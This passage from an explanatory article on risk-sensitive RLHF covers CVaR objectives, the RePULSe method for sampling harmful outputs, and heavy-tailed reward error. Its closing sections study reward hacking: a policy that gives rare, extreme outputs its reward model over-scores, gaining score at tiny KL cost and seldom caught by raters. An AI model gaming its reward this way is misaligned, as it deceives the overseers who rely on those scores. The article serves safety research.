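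But the constraint is weaker than dominance because the integral ignores quantiles where the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference policy's outputs always have a cost of 20, and the new policy's have a cost of 0 in 99.9% of cases and 5,000 in the rest. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the integral is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies a limit of κ = 10. But the average cost of the worst 1% rises from 20 to 500. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees an improvement of κ in the weighted risk only if no quantile with nonzero weight gets worse. They report that such reversals typically shrink toward zero during training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

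Their results with Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, are mixed. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, compared with 97% for the tail-weighted version, which gives more weight to the worst costs, 92% for the version with equal weights, and 88% for a version that targeted a single quantile. The tail-weighted version's worst answers were better than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher and it was less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, an AI judge preferred the tail-weighted version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

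### Seeking out low-scoring outputs

Cost limits, CVaR and dominance all change the objective, but the methods above still draw their training outputs from the policy itself. Adversarial training usually changes the prompts and then samples the policy's answers to them. Zhao and colleagues change how the answers are sampled. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model, the proposal, to produce outputs in proportion to

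π(y | x) · exp(−τ · r(x, y))

This target favors outputs that score badly but that the policy is still fairly likely to give. The number τ controls how strongly it favors low scores. Suppose τ = 1, a good answer scores +1, and the disaster scores −7. The target then multiplies the disaster's odds by e⁸, or about 3,000. The gambling policy gives the disaster once in 1,000 answers, but the target gives it about 75% of the time. The search can therefore find the disaster even when the score badly understates its severity.

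Training alternates between two tasks. The proposal learns to cover as many kinds of low-scoring output as possible, and importance weights correct for its remaining mismatch with the target. The policy is then updated to maximize

(average reward of its own outputs) − c · (average log π(y | x) of outputs from the target)

where c sets the strength of the second term. That term makes the bad outputs less likely even if the policy never samples them. It pushes equally hard on every output drawn from the target, so a score affects how often an output turns up there but not the size of each push.

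In the two-token experiment, RePULSe kept lowering the probability of bad words after the standard methods had stalled, with nearly the same average reward. Zhao and colleagues then trained two small chatbots, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts. Every method drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many policy updates. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring answers. It also seemed to resist automated attacks better, though the team tested this on only ten prompts.

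The advantage depended on training for long enough. When the KL penalty was weaker and the models were further from their final state, standard methods with twice as many updates did better. A well-trained policy, such as a leading company would have near the end of training, may also produce too few bad outputs for the proposal to learn from. Because the proposal is trained to be harmful, Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

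### Does risk aversion count severity twice?

If scores are already true utilities, training against the tail counts severity twice. The −5,000 score comes from the gambles the developer would accept, so it already reflects how much they want to avoid the disaster. If the disaster happened only once in a million answers, the gambling policy should be preferred, but its average score over the worst 0.1% of answers would be −4.0, so training against the tail at that level would rule it out.

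Tail objectives can also violate independence. Suppose a developer ranks policies by the average value of the worst half of their answers. Policy A always gives answers worth 1, and policy B gives answers worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. Now suppose the developer sends half its traffic to an old chatbot whose answers are always worth 100, and the other half to either A or B. The worst half of all answers then comes entirely from A or B, so the score is 1 with A and 2 with B, and the ranking reverses although neither policy has changed.

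Defenders of risk aversion can reply that nobody knows the true utilities. Reward models are least reliable for outputs that raters seldom see, and they tend to penalize disasters too little. Giving extra weight to the worst outputs may roughly correct for that.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the extra weight, though. If a disaster has a 99% chance of being worth −5 and a 1% chance of being worth −500,000, its expected value is about −5,000. A developer who uses this figure in an ordinary average would already reject the original gambling policy. The reply works better when a developer has reason to think the tail scores are too mild but can't measure by how much. Even then, choosing α amounts to guessing the size of the error.

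The extra weight also magnifies other errors. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, point out that CVaR can multiply a tail episode's weight by up to 1/α. They study comparisons in which an adversary flips some of the raters' choices. In their upper bound on the resulting loss, the part due to ordinary noise grows with 1/√α and the part due to flipped choices grows with 1/α. At α = 1%, these factors are 10 and 100. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the reward estimate is most uncertain, which reduced losses in their simulations.

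### Rare outputs that score too high

Errors at the top of the scale can be just as hard for raters to catch. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward model's error. Whether the KL penalty keeps a policy from exploiting X depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

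Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A score of a million or more then occurs once in a trillion outputs. A new policy could give such outputs once in 100,000 answers and otherwise copy the reference. Such outputs score 2 million on average, so this raises the policy's average score by about 20, but the KL divergence is only

0.00001 × log(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.00016

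Best-of-4 sampling, for comparison, has a divergence of about 0.64. A policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence if its extreme outputs are rare enough and score high enough, while its true value stays about the same as the reference policy's. A rater who read 1,000 answers would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

If the chance of a score above t fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, giving scores of a million or more just as often would require a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

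Their experiments suggest that the reward models of the time were light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 text sequences from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on very improbable sequences. Giving one of these sequences 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, they tested only two open models, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed. They warn that future sources of reward could behave differently. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

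A developer can rule out this failure by capping high scores. CVaR has a similar effect, since an output earns no extra credit for scoring above the threshold. But a floor of −10 on low scores would treat the gambling policy's disaster as only 1/500 as harmful as it is.
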